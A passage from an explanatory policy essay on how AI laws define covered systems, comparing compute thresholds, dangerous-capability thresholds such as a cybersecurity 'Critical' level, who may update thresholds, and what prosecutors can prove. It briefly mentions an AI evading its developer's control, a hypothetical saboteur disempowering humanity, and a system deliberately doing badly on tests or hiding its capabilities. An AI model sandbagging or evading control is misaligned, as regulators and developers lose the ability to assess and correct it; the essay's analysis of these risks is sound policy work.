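| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 operations and $50 million, with heavier duties above $500 million | A discussion draft from June |

Many of the Illinois duties don't begin until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment, postponed other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models already apply.

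### Specific dangerous abilities

AI companies' own safety frameworks come closest to regulating the abilities people fear. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at this level, and on 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

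The developer can make this judgement before release, but only after training at least part of the model. Outsiders have to rely on the developer's tests unless it gives them access. California's law makes such frameworks partly binding. Large frontier developers have to publish one and follow it, but they write the thresholds themselves. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden. An auditor can more easily check whether a company followed its framework than whether the framework was strict enough.

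Legislators can also name the dangers in the law. The Obernolte-Trahan draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must occur in one of several listed ways, such as a model giving help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The draft uses computation and revenue to decide which developers it covers, and uses this definition to set out which risks they should look for.

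A threshold for dangerous abilities would cover the invented saboteur, which can disempower humanity although it is worse than people in most fields. The threshold also has no maximum, because a system that can break into well-defended networks doesn't lose that ability as it improves. But a system far above human level might have dangerous abilities that nobody thought to list, which is why Shah and colleagues left superintelligence out of their safety plan. Such a system might also deliberately do badly on a test. S. 2938 includes an AI system "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" among the incidents that the Department of Energy would test for.

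### Who can change the thresholds

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to change the EU's threshold when technology makes that necessary. The Commission makes these rules itself, and they take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The threshold remains 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July, which the Commission's site still displayed in late November.

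S. 2938 would make updating much harder. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but it wouldn't take effect until Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. That requires votes in both chambers and normally the president's signature, which is almost as much approval as a new law needs. The testing programme would last seven years unless Congress renewed it. If efficiency tripled every year and the threshold stayed the same, an ability that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need less than 10^23 seven years later.

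The Commission can also supplement the computing threshold with tests of ability. A study in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining a model's scores on several existing tests, including science questions, competition mathematics and programming. A statistical method would set the weight of each test, and a model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its total reached a threshold based on a reference model that regulators choose. This would catch an efficient model that used little computation. However, regulators would need harder tests once most new models got nearly everything right.

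### What a regulator or prosecutor can prove

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for thresholds based on computation in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that computation is currently the most suitable way to identify models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with ability and risk, and outsiders can verify it early. In the study for the Commission, Heim and his colleagues still call computation the best available proxy but acknowledge that its link with ability has weakened.

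The computer scientist Sara Hooker is much more critical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that such thresholds could lock in particular technologies and business models.

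*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Definitions based on human level directly describe what deserves scrutiny, but this makes them hard to use in court. A prosecutor trying to prove that a system exceeds people across most domains would need experts to testify about which domains count and which people to compare it with, and the defence could find experts who disagreed. The prosecutor might need only a company's computing records to prove that it used more than 10^26 operations.

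The EU's arrangement gets some of the benefits of both ability and computation thresholds. Ability is the legal test, and computation mainly determines who has the burden of proof. Above 10^25 operations, the developer has to show that its model doesn't belong in the class, and below that the Commission has to show that it does. An outdated threshold therefore doesn't decide which models belong in the class, though it can leave the Commission with more models to assess than it has staff for.

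This works partly because mistakes have fairly minor consequences. If the presumption applies to a harmless model, its developer loses some time and money on tests and paperwork. Under a criminal ban, the same mistake could send someone to prison, so the prosecutor would have to prove what the system can do, not just how many operations were used to train it.
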